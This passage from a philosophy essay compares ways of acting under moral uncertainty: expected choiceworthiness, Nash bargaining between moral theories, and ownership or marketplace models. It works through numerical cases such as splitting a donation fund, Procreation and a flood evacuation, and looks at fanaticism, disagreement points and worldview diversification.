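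MEC almost never recommends such a split. When value is proportional to money on both theories, expected choiceworthiness is a straight line in λ, so it is highest at one end and James should give everything to one cause, unless there is an exact tie and every split is equally good. MEC can favour a split if each extra pound does less good than the last. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report, anecdotally, that many people feel a strong pull towards splitting even when returns arguably don't diminish, and the Nash formula would justify splitting in those cases.

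When there are only two options and nothing to divide, the same algebra gives a less welcome result, a lottery in which each option's chance equals the credence in the theory that favours it. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is fine and 0.4 that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it might well be appropriate to abstain. Yet with the worst option as the disagreement point, the formula gives a 60 per cent chance of eating meat, however terrible meat-eating is on the second theory. Proportional chances voting produces the same lottery in a parliament with no deals to make. Stakes can affect the bargain only when there are more than two options or when several decisions are bargained over together.

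### Scales and copies

The formula ignores stakes in these cases because it makes no intertheoretic comparisons. If we multiply every value on theory 2 by 1,000, we add p₂ log 1000 to the score of every option, and the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to a theory's values changes nothing either, since the disagreement value rises by the same amount. James never has to say how to weigh relieving poverty against relieving animal suffering, which is just what he is unsure about.

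This also limits fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention someone who is almost sure that ordinary morality is right about holidays, but has a slight credence that taking one is as bad as walking past a drowning child. Under MEC, she might never be allowed another holiday. Suppose instead that she divides her holiday money by the Nash formula, that the holiday is better on the ordinary view, and that on both views value is proportional to spending. If her credence in the demanding view were 1 per cent, she would spend 1 per cent of the money on what that view recommends. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude only that the Nash approach is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC, because with some disagreement points a theory with a tiny credence can still determine the choice. They also leave open whether fanaticism is a fault.

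Unlike "my favourite theory", the formula also gives the same answer when someone splits a theory into identical copies. A theory with a credence of 0.6 contributes a factor of x^0.6, where x is its gain. Two copies with credences of 0.3 each contribute x^0.3 × x^0.3, which is also x^0.6. Nash's original formula lacks these exponents, so listing a theory twice would double its influence.

### A coin flip for the whole fund

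Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection is that their model ranks James's split, the case that seemed to favour it, equally with a weighted coin flip. A 70/30 split gives a value of 0.7 on theory 1 and 0.3 on theory 2. If James instead flips a coin with a 70 per cent chance of giving the whole fund to poverty and a 30 per cent chance of giving it all to animals, the expected values are also 0.7 and 0.3. The formula uses only the expected value on each theory, so it treats the two options as equally good.

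People who want to split their donations generally would not be just as happy to flip a coin for the whole sum, so the formula recommends the split without capturing why people want it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that MEC handles the case better. Perhaps value is not proportional to money in such cases, and then MEC can recommend a split too. If it is proportional, they suggest, splitting may be no better than giving everything to one cause, even if our first intuitions favor it.

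Another of their examples shows that this kind of risk aversion offers little protection. In it, two states of the world are equally likely, and the person has equal credence in two theories.

| Option | State 1: value on theories 1 and 2 | State 2: value on theories 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Constant | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

If a unit of value means the same on both theories, MEC ranks the options equally. With disagreement values of zero, the alternating option has an expected value of 1.5 on each theory and a weighted product of 1.5. The constant option's expected values are 2 and 1, so its product is only about 1.41, and the Nash formula favours the alternating option as morally safer. But in either state, the alternating option is worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, just like the constant option, so it only looks safer before the state is known.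 Because the formula uses only each theory's expected values, it can also rate a gamble between outcomes that are superb or dreadful on every theory as highly as a safe option.

One possible defence of the coin is that if thousands of donors each flipped one, their combined donations would come very close to the 70/30 split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a separate problem, coordination between donors.

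Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a starker lottery. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless someone pushes George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. A person with a credence of 0.1 that they ought to push him would do so with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their remedy comes from Bostrom's parliament. The theories bargain as though the lottery were real, but the person then takes the most likely option, which here means not pushing George.

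This remedy would not help James if he used Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula. If the theories agreed on the split, poverty would get 70 per cent of the fund. If they agreed on the coin flip, which the formula ranks equally with the split, the remedy would have him donate the whole fund to poverty instead. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this by changing the model so that the fund is split proportionally if the theories reach no deal.

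### Choices that do not fit together

The preference for mixtures conflicts with the independence axiom, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. If L is at least as good as M, the axiom implies that a lottery offering some chance of L, and otherwise N, is at least as good as the same lottery with M in place of L. Suppose two theories have equal credences and disagreement values of zero, and that option A is worth (1, 0) and option B is worth (0, 1). Each option has a product of zero, so they tie, and the axiom implies that an equal mixture of the two is exactly as good as A. But the mixture is worth 0.5 on both theories and has a product of 0.5, so it ranks above both options.

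Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from MEC has to violate one of the axioms. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, take it more seriously. They rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the decision-maker and all the theories satisfy the standard axioms, and the decision-maker never goes against a preference that all the theories share, then she must be maximising a weighted sum of the theories' values. The weights also have to be the same in every decision, but under the Nash rule they change with how much each theory gains in each bargain.

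Hänni and Popper's example has two decisions and two theories with equal credences. The first decision is between options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number is the value on theory 1 and the second is the value on theory 2. The Nash solution is an even lottery, worth (0.5, 0.5). The second decision is between (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the solution is again an even lottery, now worth (1, 0.5). A unit of value on theory 2 therefore counts the same as a unit on theory 1 in the first decision and twice as much in the second.

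Applying the Nash rule to one decision at a time can turn out worse on every theory, which is the same defect that cyclic majorities cause in the parliament. If each theory's values add up across the two decisions, the two lotteries are worth (1.5, 1) in total. The person could instead follow theory 2 in the first decision and theory 1 in the second, for a total of (2, 1). Or they could follow theory 2 in the first and give theory 1's option a 90 per cent chance in the second, for a total of (1.8, 1.1), which is better than the two lotteries on both theories.

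A single bargain over both decisions would avoid the loss, since its Nash solution is (2, 1). In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny faces one choice about killing and another about a donation, and the solution likewise depends on whether she treats the choices separately or together.

### MEC with equalised scales

A fair comparison needs a version of MEC that also works without prior intertheoretic comparisons. Intertheoretic comparisons can be hard to make even between closely related theories. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. One could see it as utilitarianism with extra concern for the badly off or with less concern for the well off, and nothing in the theory seems to settle which is right.

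The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the theories' ranges, so that each theory's best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, and then applying MEC. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. They do this by dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose there are ten options. One theory gives five of them a value of 1 and five a value of 0, and another gives one option a value of 1 and nine a value of 0. The ranges are equal, but the second theory's standard deviation is 0.3 against 0.5 for the first, so variance normalisation gives more weight to the second theory's preference for its best option.

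MacAskill and colleagues argue that only variance normalisation gives every theory an "equal say". *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the method for comparing people's utilities as well as theories, arguing that the two problems are formally the same.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate a weakness of these methods with the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is torn between two forms of utilitarianism.

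| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiment is a hopeless proposal and should not affect the choice among the other options, but under range normalisation it does. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views. Without the experiment, the disease project scores 0.7 and the other two options score 0.5. With it, cash scores 0.93 and the disease project 0.91, so cash wins. The experiment widens the first view's range, which shrinks the normalised differences among the other options on that view. Variance normalisation produces the same reversal.

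The Nash rule also has this problem if the disagreement point depends on the worst available option. It selects the disease project when the rat experiment is unavailable, but cash when it is available. Either method can avoid the problem by ignoring any option that is worse than another on one view and no better on the other, so this case gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

MEC can also lead to inconsistent choices, depending on how it scales the theories. In Hänni and Popper's pair of decisions, rescaling each theory by its range in each decision would make both decisions exact ties. Someone could then permissibly choose (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1), when (2, 1) was available. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation, like other approaches that avoid intertheoretic comparisons, can prescribe a series of choices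 that is worse on every theory. Fixing the scales once, over all possible options, and keeping the weights constant would satisfy Harsanyi's theorem, but someone would have to decide which options count as possible.

The clearest remaining difference between MEC and the Nash rule is over James's fund. With a credence of 0.7 in theory 1, he would give everything to poverty under MEC with equalised ranges, but would split the money or flip the weighted coin under the Nash rule.

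### The change of verdict

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). They objected to the kind of moral risk aversion that makes a coin flip as good as a split, and to the approach's dependence on how one groups decisions. They thought the best argument for the opposite view would appeal to the problem of fanaticism. Plant (2022) replied to the draft in *Wheeling and dealing* and tentatively reached the opposite conclusion.

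The version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt published in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining than their working paper. According to its abstract, the bargaining model behaves in many of the ways that supporters of the moral parliament had hoped, but so does MEC with equalised scales, and which is superior seems "an open question". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude, in a passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC but "neither is it clearly inferior". The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre that issued the working paper, still displays an abstract in which they tentatively prefer MEC.

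Both complaints remain in the published text, from which Kaczmarek and colleagues cite passages on randomising and on the grouping of decisions. Still, the later verdict seems better. MEC with scales reset for each decision also depends on how one groups decisions, so that complaint does not clearly distinguish the two approaches. The coin-flip complaint does distinguish them, but it is decisive against bargaining only for someone who already doubts that James should split the fund.

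### Power in place of credence

To apply the formula to groups, we can replace the credences with shares of power. Suppose two groups want all the galaxies for incompatible purposes, both value them linearly, and neither would get anything without a deal. The calculation is the same as for James, so each group's share of the galaxies equals its share of power. If there are 20 billion galaxies, a group with a millionth of the power would get 20,000 of them, which is an enormous territory but only a millionth of the value the group could have attained. If the groups could keep some resources without a deal, the weights apply only to the gains from cooperation.

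The formula also implies that a group cannot increase its share by caring more intensely about everything, since multiplying all its values by ten leaves the solution unchanged. A bloc that splits into two groups with identical values also gains nothing if their combined power stays the same. That condition matters for real groups, which may form coalitions because they are more powerful together.

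The coin flip is less troubling here. Two groups that value galaxies linearly in the formula's sense would be indifferent between a lottery for all of them and a division in proportion to power. If a group with 10 per cent of the power refused to exchange a tenth of the galaxies for a 10 per cent chance of having them all, its value function would not be linear but would flatten as its share grew, and the formula would favour a division over the lottery. If a group gets nearly everything it values from a single galaxy, its share no longer tracks its power, because further galaxies add almost nothing to the logarithm of its gain.

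## Ownership in proportion to credence

In the parliament and the Nash model, the theories decide together how to use all of a person's resources. Another approach is to give each theory its own share of the person's money and time. The simplest such rule, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Proportionality, is that a person with x per cent credence in a theory should use x per cent of their resources as that theory recommends. The Nash formula would divide James's charitable fund in the same way.

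The rule can't guide a choice when there is nothing to divide, as when someone must either push George in front of the trolley or leave him alone. It can also waste all of the person's resources, because it doesn't account for how the theories' separate projects affect one another.

### Procreation

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the waste with a case called Procreation. Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which says that adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, which says that creating people is gravely wrong even if they would be happy. She can fund a fertility charity, which leads to two extra births, or a contraception charity, which prevents two. She can also buy bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. Under Proportionality, she splits her money equally between the fertility and contraception charities. Both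 theories rate this split no higher than throwing the money away, and both rate buying bed nets higher.

The two halves of Jane need a binding agreement. It isn't enough for each half to know what the other is doing. Whatever happens to the anti-natalist money, the utilitarian money does more good on the utilitarian view if it goes to fertility, and the same is true in reverse.

Let f, c and m be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest values like these:

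utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, and giving everything to bed nets is worth 3 on both. If the even split is the disagreement point, the Nash product is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is highest when all the money goes to bed nets.

With unequal credences, the compromise is only partial. If Jane has 70 per cent credence in utilitarianism, the proportional split is worth 4 to the utilitarian side and −4 to the anti-natalist side. The utilitarian side would lose if all the money went to bed nets, which are worth only 3, but both sides can gain if only part of it does. The Nash solution puts about 34 per cent into fertility and 66 per cent into nets. In an earlier version of this model, Plant thought that a side with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with a side that had £1. The richer side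 would refuse to move all its money, but each side could move £1 to a project they both like, since those two pounds were only cancelling each other out.

### A market inside one person

Lloyd's Property Rights Theory, presented in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, is the most detailed account of the ownership model. Lloyd sees moral uncertainty as partly a problem of scarcity. With unlimited money, James could fully fund both of his causes and would have nothing to decide. Societies often handle scarcity through property and trade, and Lloyd applies them to the moral theories that one person finds plausible.

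Each theory gets an imaginary agent who is certain that the theory is true. The agent starts with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in the theory, and can use that share in any way open to the person. Agents can also trade resources and make contracts about how to use them, and they do so whenever a deal is better for each of them than acting alone. When no further deal would help, the market is in equilibrium, and the person should carry out the agents' combined actions.

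In Lloyd's simplest case, Distribution, an investment banker plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. The theories' agents have nothing to offer each other, so they don't trade, and 60 per cent of the money goes to health and 40 per cent to climate. Under the Nash formula, however, a risk-averse theory can get less than its share with the disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider.

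In Double Distribution, the agents own time as well as money. Kathleen has to choose a career and decide where to donate. On her climate theory, the world most needs research by people like her, while on her health theory it most needs donations. Lloyd leaves the figures open, so suppose her credence is 40 per cent in the climate theory and 60 per cent in the health theory. Suppose also that she has 40 working years ahead of her and £50,000 more than she needs to live on, and that she can earn £80,000 a year in software or £30,000 in climate research.

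The climate agent starts with 16 years and £20,000, and the health agent with 24 years and £30,000. If they don't trade, Kathleen spends 16 years in research and 24 in software. She gives £500,000 to climate charities and £1.95 million to global health.

But the climate agent would rather have more research than more donations. It can offer its entire £500,000, plus the wages from any extra research, in return for some of the health agent's years. Each year that moves from software to research costs the health agent £50,000, the difference between the two wages, so it would give up at most ten years for the £500,000. If the climate agent values a year of research as much as £125,000 in climate donations, it would want at least four. Suppose they settle on seven. Kathleen then works 23 years in research and 17 in software, and gives £2.1 million, all of it to global health. The health agent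 gains £150,000, and the climate agent pays £500,000 for research it values at £875,000.

Any number of years between four and ten would benefit both agents, so the model needs a rule for choosing one. Lloyd avoids the Nash solution because it requires numerical values that some moral theories may not provide. He instead uses Position Maximin, which considers every Pareto-efficient deal that leaves no agent worse off than having no deal. For each of these deals, the rule calculates the fraction of the alternatives that each agent likes no better than that deal. It then selects the deal whose lowest fraction is highest, which in Kathleen's case is the midpoint, seven years.

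The result changes if climate research has to be a full-time career, because the climate agent would then need to buy all 24 of the health agent's years. It could pay at most £1.22 million, which is its £20,000 plus 40 years of research wages, while the health agent can raise £1.95 million by keeping its time. The health agent therefore doesn't sell, so Kathleen works in software throughout and splits her £3.25 million 60/40 between health and climate.

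### Lottery tickets for indivisible choices

When there is nothing to divide, the agents own chances to decide what the person does. Lloyd gives each agent a section of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals the credence in its theory. The agent whose section contains a randomly drawn number makes the decision. Before the draw, agents can sell their sections or agree on what the winner will do.

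Kaczmarek and colleagues use the same device in a case about a flooded mine, with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. The decision-maker has equal credence in Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's view, on which it counts for less (here, a quarter as much).

| Option | Survivors | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
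|---|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 6 giraffes, 12 canaries | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | None | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts, the literal application of Proportionality, kills every animal. Under the lottery without a deal, Singer's agent can expect 15 and Kagan's 7.5. Both do better by agreeing to block neither shaft, whoever wins. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give the values of that option as 16 and 8, which do not match the number of survivors, but the verdict is the same.)

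If the agents cannot agree, the draw determines the outcome. When a resource comes in many indivisible units, Lloyd holds a separate draw for each one. With 100 equal grants and a credence of 0.6, a theory would usually win between 50 and 70, close to a proportional split. A single draw for all 100 would give everything to one side.

### Small credences, small budgets

Kaczmarek and colleagues claim that the Moral Marketplace Theory avoids the problem of fanaticism. Suppose someone is almost certain that she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation but has a tiny credence in a religion that says another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. If saving a soul is valuable enough according to that religion, then under MEC she should give her whole donation to the religious charity. In the marketplace, if her credence in the religion is 0.1 per cent, only £1 in every £1,000 is allocated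 according to it, however much is at stake.

Plant defends this result with a pair of cases. In the first, a person can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, the person can either save one life or convert someone to a religion that values a conversion as much as saving a billion lives. The person's credence in that religion is one in a million. It seems to Plant that choosing the conversion is a mistake but taking the chance in the first case is not. MEC treats the two options alike. Someone who sees no difference between the cases could still accept fanaticism in both.

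The claim holds for the religious charity, which does no harm according to the other view. It fails in some cases where a small budget can do a lot of damage, because ownership limits what an agent can spend but not what other agents will pay to change its spending.

Suppose that a person has £100 to give, with 99 per cent credence in theory A and 1 per cent in theory B. Each pound spent on A's favourite cause is worth 1 on A. Each pound spent on B's favourite cause is worth 1 on B but does 20 units of harm on A. A third, harmless project is worth 0.5 per pound on B and nothing on A. Without a deal, A's agent spends £99 on A's favourite cause and B's agent spends £1 on B's, so the outcome is worth 99 − 20 = 79 on A. A's agent would therefore agree to put up to £21 of the £100 into the harmless project to prevent the harm.

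Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula, so credence affects the bargain only through the initial shares. With these figures, the harmless project gets £11.50. If B's favourite cause did 200 units of harm per pound, the harmless project would get the whole £100. With credences as exponents, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, it would get £2.19 in the first case and £3.99 in the second. The choice of formula therefore determines here whether a theory with 1 per cent credence can redirect the entire budget, although Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the choice unimportant for their purposes.

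A model that ignores the size of the stakes has another drawback. Lloyd imagines someone who shifts her credence from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. Under Property Rights Theory, this makes no difference to what she should do. Lloyd replies that such comparisons between theories are impossible. His example is total and average utilitarianism. Suppose that one unit of total happiness counts as much on the total view as one unit of average happiness does on the average view. If the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves, the change matters 12 billion times as much on the total view, which is implausible. A different exchange rate makes the average view implausibly dominant in other cases.

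That is a good reason to doubt that these two theories have a common scale, but a weaker reason to doubt that any two theories do. Lloyd admits he has no conclusive argument for the general claim.

### How much morality can demand

Kaczmarek and colleagues also claim to dissolve the problem of demandingness. A man has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when the Against Malaria Foundation asks for the money. He is confident in common-sense morality, which permits him to give the money away but does not require it. He also has some credence in Singer's view, on which keeping it is seriously wrong. Giving is permissible on both views, so to avoid any risk of serious wrongdoing, he should give everything, however small his credence in Singer's view.

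In the marketplace, Singer's agent controls only its own share. Plant estimates that someone with a 10 per cent credence in Singer's view would give about 10 per cent of their resources, or slightly more. Kaczmarek and colleagues allow the man either to give away everything or to give only Singer's share and put the rest towards the car.

This freedom depends on the common-sense agent being indifferent between the car and the donation. But if it is indifferent, giving everything is better for Singer's agent and no worse for the common-sense agent, and one of the conditions behind the Nash solution rules out any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making the other worse off. Kaczmarek and colleagues simply stipulate that both choices are appropriate. An indifferent agent would also give up its entire share in exchange for anything it cared about even slightly.

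It is also unclear whether the agent should be indifferent. In common-sense morality, giving up a car to save a child is usually considered admirable but not required. If the agent prefers whatever is more choiceworthy according to its theory, as the model assumes, it would donate as well. The man keeps his freedom only if his own projects have positive weight in common-sense morality. In that case the claim is plausible, and his moral obligations grow with his credence in Singer's view.

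### From credence to a share

One can object that the model assumes the proportional split it should justify. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, credence is a bargaining weight, and a proportional split follows only under certain conditions. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each theory ownership of its share from the start. They acknowledge that their model "builds in" Proportionality as the default, so it gives little independent support to the intuition that donors like James should split their money.

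That intuition could be a bias. Lloyd notes that when a provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, many investors put four fifths of their savings into bonds. If it offers four stock funds and one bond fund, they put four fifths into stocks. They split their money evenly across the funds out of habit, which is a poor way to handle risk. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about empirical uncertainty.

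The other cases don't settle the matter either. In Procreation, if credences are equal and the values above are on a common scale, MEC also selects bed nets, because the other two charities have an expected value of zero. The argument for ownership therefore depends largely on whether one thinks the banker in Distribution should split her money.

### Worldview diversification

Some large donors already divide their money between moral outlooks. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation Karnofsky co-founded, puts significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Karnofsky estimates that if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, campaigns against cages for hens do about 10,000 times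 as much good per dollar as a leading malaria charity. If hens do not matter morally, the campaigns do no good.

One of his arguments is that spreading money across worldviews can do more good when returns diminish. Suppose one of ten worldviews offers opportunities five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any of them only doubles the good done. Putting all the money into the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while spreading it evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. A supporter of MEC could accept this argument without dividing the money among imaginary agents.

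Another argument is closer to bargaining. People with different values who did not yet know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did would fund everyone's most important causes. On the same assumption about returns, the rich person would lose only half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain far more. Karnofsky does not recommend diversification to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, whereas proportionality applies to donations of any size.

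In 2018, Open Philanthropy described a plan to divide its capital into "buckets", one for each worldview, that might act like agents and make deals with each other. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of the money, proposes imagining each bucket as a different person with different values.

Open Philanthropy based the size of the buckets partly on credence, but it also wanted to give more to worldviews with more at stake or with unusually good opportunities. It expected to devote more than half its capital to the long-term future and about 10 per cent to "straightforward charity". It intended the 10 per cent as a minimum, partly to show a serious commitment to helping people in need.

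The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which centre on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, but has no precise formula. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. Its practice shows that donors can keep a separate budget for each worldview, but gives little support to the rule that a worldview held with x per cent credence should direct exactly x per cent of the money.

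### Galaxies as property

Of the models so far, ownership comes closest to a bargain between groups over the reachable universe. Groups would probably begin with some resources of their own and exchange them. The Milky Way deal can be seen as a swap in which the majority gives up its claims on distant galaxies and the utilitarians give up theirs in the Milky Way. There is also less need to invent a disagreement point, since each group could keep using what it already had. Groups could face a cosmic version of Procreation, in which one fills its galaxies with people and another works to prevent it. Like the two halves of Jane, both could gain by spending the resources on something else they value.

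Ownership would also make it harder for a majority to ban what a minority values. If the utilitarians owned their galaxies, a majority that slightly disliked the happy minds there would have to pay them to stop creating those minds, and such mild distaste would hardly justify the payment. In a similar example from Lloyd, someone who knows embarrassing facts about you may share them unless you pay for a nondisclosure agreement. But the same right would protect a group that used its galaxies to create suffering, and everyone else would have to pay that group to stop.

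Lloyd also assumes that the agents expect their contracts to be "rigorously enforced". Real groups would need someone or something to enforce theirs. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI might make unbreakable contracts, but the deals would then depend on this prediction about technology being right.

Dividing resources fairly at the start is harder between groups than within one person. A person's credences give each moral theory a share that is at least arguably fair, but a group might own its galaxies because it arrived first or conquered them. Voluntary trade can leave every group better off than it was at the start, but it doesn't correct an unjust starting point. Groups whose values are linear in resources and whose aims are incompatible would have nothing to trade, so their initial shares would not change.

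Above all, ownership has to be secure. Plant considers whether the theory with the most credence might simply overpower the others. He answers that a weaker theory could later refuse to cooperate when the stronger one wanted its resources, so the stronger theory usually does better to bargain. Groups that expect to need each other again have the same reason for restraint, but a group able to seize every galaxy at once would not.

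## The disagreement point: what happens without a deal

A group that could seize every galaxy has little reason to bargain, because it would do so well without a deal. In any negotiation, a party that stands to gain little from an agreement has the stronger bargaining position, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note. The other side has more to lose if the talks fail, so it will concede more to get a deal.

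The effect is easy to calculate when two parties divide a resource that both value linearly. Let d₁ and d₂ be the shares they would have without a deal, and let their weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. The Nash solution gives the first party

d₁ + p₁ × (1 − d₁ − d₂)

Each party keeps what it would have had without a deal and gets a share of the surplus equal to its weight. The first party's total share is capped at 1, the whole resource, and can't go below 0. With equal weights and nothing to fall back on, the parties split the resource evenly. If the first party could instead secure 0.4 by itself, its share rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

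The first party also gets 0.7 if it still has nothing to fall back on but failure would leave the second party at −0.4, which is worse than nothing. The first party's share is then 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Under this formula, a party gains as much from worsening its rival's prospects without a deal as from improving its own by the same amount.

### Four defaults for one person

Moral theories don't literally negotiate, so whoever models a bargain between them has to decide what would happen without a deal. There are four main candidates for this disagreement point.

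One possible disagreement point, used in the earlier calculations, is the worst available outcome for each theory. The person may be unable to bring this about, because the theories can have different worst outcomes. For example, James cannot give his whole fund to animals and also give it all to poverty.

Another candidate is the random dictator point. A lottery selects one theory, with chances equal to the person's credences, and the person does what that theory ranks highest. This definition is incomplete if the selected theory ranks several actions joint highest and the other theories don't rank those actions equally.

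The default could also be that the person does nothing, or does whatever is best apart from moral considerations. In the ownership models of Lloyd and of Kaczmarek and colleagues, if there is no deal, each theory's agent uses its own share of the resources as the theory recommends.

In James's original case, where his credence in theory 1 is 0.7, all four defaults lead to the same 70/30 split if unspent money is worth nothing on either theory. But suppose his credence in theory 1 is 0.8 and there is also a joint charity, worth 0.7 per pound on both theories. The formula then divides the money between poverty and the joint charity. Poverty gets a third if the default is the worst outcome or doing nothing, and 64 per cent if it is the random dictator point or each theory's own share. The fund is worth 0.80 on theory 1 and 0.47 on theory 2 under the first split, and 0.89 and 0.25 under the second.

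The majority theory does better under the second pair of defaults because its credence counts twice, once as its bargaining weight and once in what it would get without a deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues' version of the formula avoids this double counting by leaving credences out of the exponents, and it gives poverty 52 per cent.

Making inaction the disagreement point can give a veto to a theory with almost no credence, even though inaction seems like the most neutral default. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that they ought to push George in front of the trolley and has 1 per cent credence in a theory that forbids it. If they do nothing, George is safe, which is the best available outcome on the second theory. On that theory, any chance of pushing him is worse than no deal, so the only possible agreement is to leave him alone.

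No fact about the person settles which disagreement point is right, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge a disagreement point by the advice it produces. In the published version, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also want it to be "reasonably simple and elegant". This is a reasonable way to build a model, but if someone chose the disagreement point because it produced sensible advice, that advice is not much evidence that bargaining is the right approach.

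Lloyd objects to this method. He derives his own default from the principle that each theory is entitled to a fair share of the person's resources, or to a fair chance to decide when there is nothing to divide. This leaves less room for adjustment, but someone who doubts that credence entitles a theory to anything has no reason to accept the principle.

### How a theory with 1 per cent credence can win

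With some disagreement points, a theory with a tiny credence gets exactly what it recommends. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens in a choice between two options. Let a₁ be the option that theory 1 favours and a₂ the option that theory 2 favours. The Nash solution is a₂, with no chance of a₁, if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first fraction is what theory 1 loses if a₂ is the outcome, divided by what it loses if bargaining fails, so it is small when failure would be a catastrophe according to theory 1. The second fraction is close to 1 when failure is hardly worse than a₁ according to theory 2.

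For example, suppose an official has to choose a plan for evacuating a town before a flood. Plan A is slightly faster, and plan B spares a nature reserve. The official has a credence of 0.99 in a theory on which only people matter, and 0.01 in one on which only wild nature matters. Each theory gives its preferred plan a value of 1 and the other plan a value of 0. If there is no agreement, nobody leaves the town. That has a value of −200 on the first theory and −0.5 on the second, only a little worse than plan A's 0.

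The left side of the condition is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The right side is (1/200) × (1.5/1) = 0.0075. The condition holds, so the official chooses plan B because of a theory she is 99 per cent sure is false.

The logarithmic form of the Nash rule shows why. Suppose the official starts from plan B and moves a small probability ε to plan A. The first theory's gain over disagreement is 200, so the change adds 0.99 × ε/200, or about 0.0050ε, to the weighted sum of logarithms. The second theory's gain is only 1.5, so the change subtracts 0.01 × ε/1.5, or about 0.0067ε. The sum falls, so the rule still selects plan B.

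If failure is worth −100 on the first theory instead of −200, the right side rises to 0.015 and the condition no longer holds. The solution is then a lottery with a 51.5 per cent chance of plan B, which is still a good result for the second theory. That theory gets plan B outright only if failure is worth −148.5 or less on the first theory. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the chance of plan B is 1 per cent, matching the official's credence in the second theory. If failure were worth −200 on both theories, she would choose plan A.

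Fanaticism usually comes from enormous stakes on the theory with the tiny credence. Here they are on the first theory, which has the higher credence. Failure to agree would be a disaster for people, so the first theory's agent would accept almost any plan, and the second theory's agent can hold out for the one it likes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the result is unsurprising given how weak the first theory's bargaining position is, but that this explanation won't reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism. It shouldn't reassure them, because the official is in no danger of failing to agree with herself and could choose plan A at once.

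Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining resists fanaticism because every party has to find the outcome acceptable. But this requirement gives a party little protection when having no deal is worth −200 to it, because even a very bad outcome can then be acceptable.

The random dictator point and the own-share rule would not produce this result, because both base the default on what the theories recommend, and neither theory recommends leaving everyone in the town. A default of doing nothing would produce it, and so would the worst-outcome rule if staying put counts as an option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy for that rule is to ignore options off the Pareto frontier, which would restore the point (0, 0). They think it is unclear whether real worries about fanaticism, such as devoting one's life to insects because they might be able to suffer, meet the condition.

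### The price of caution

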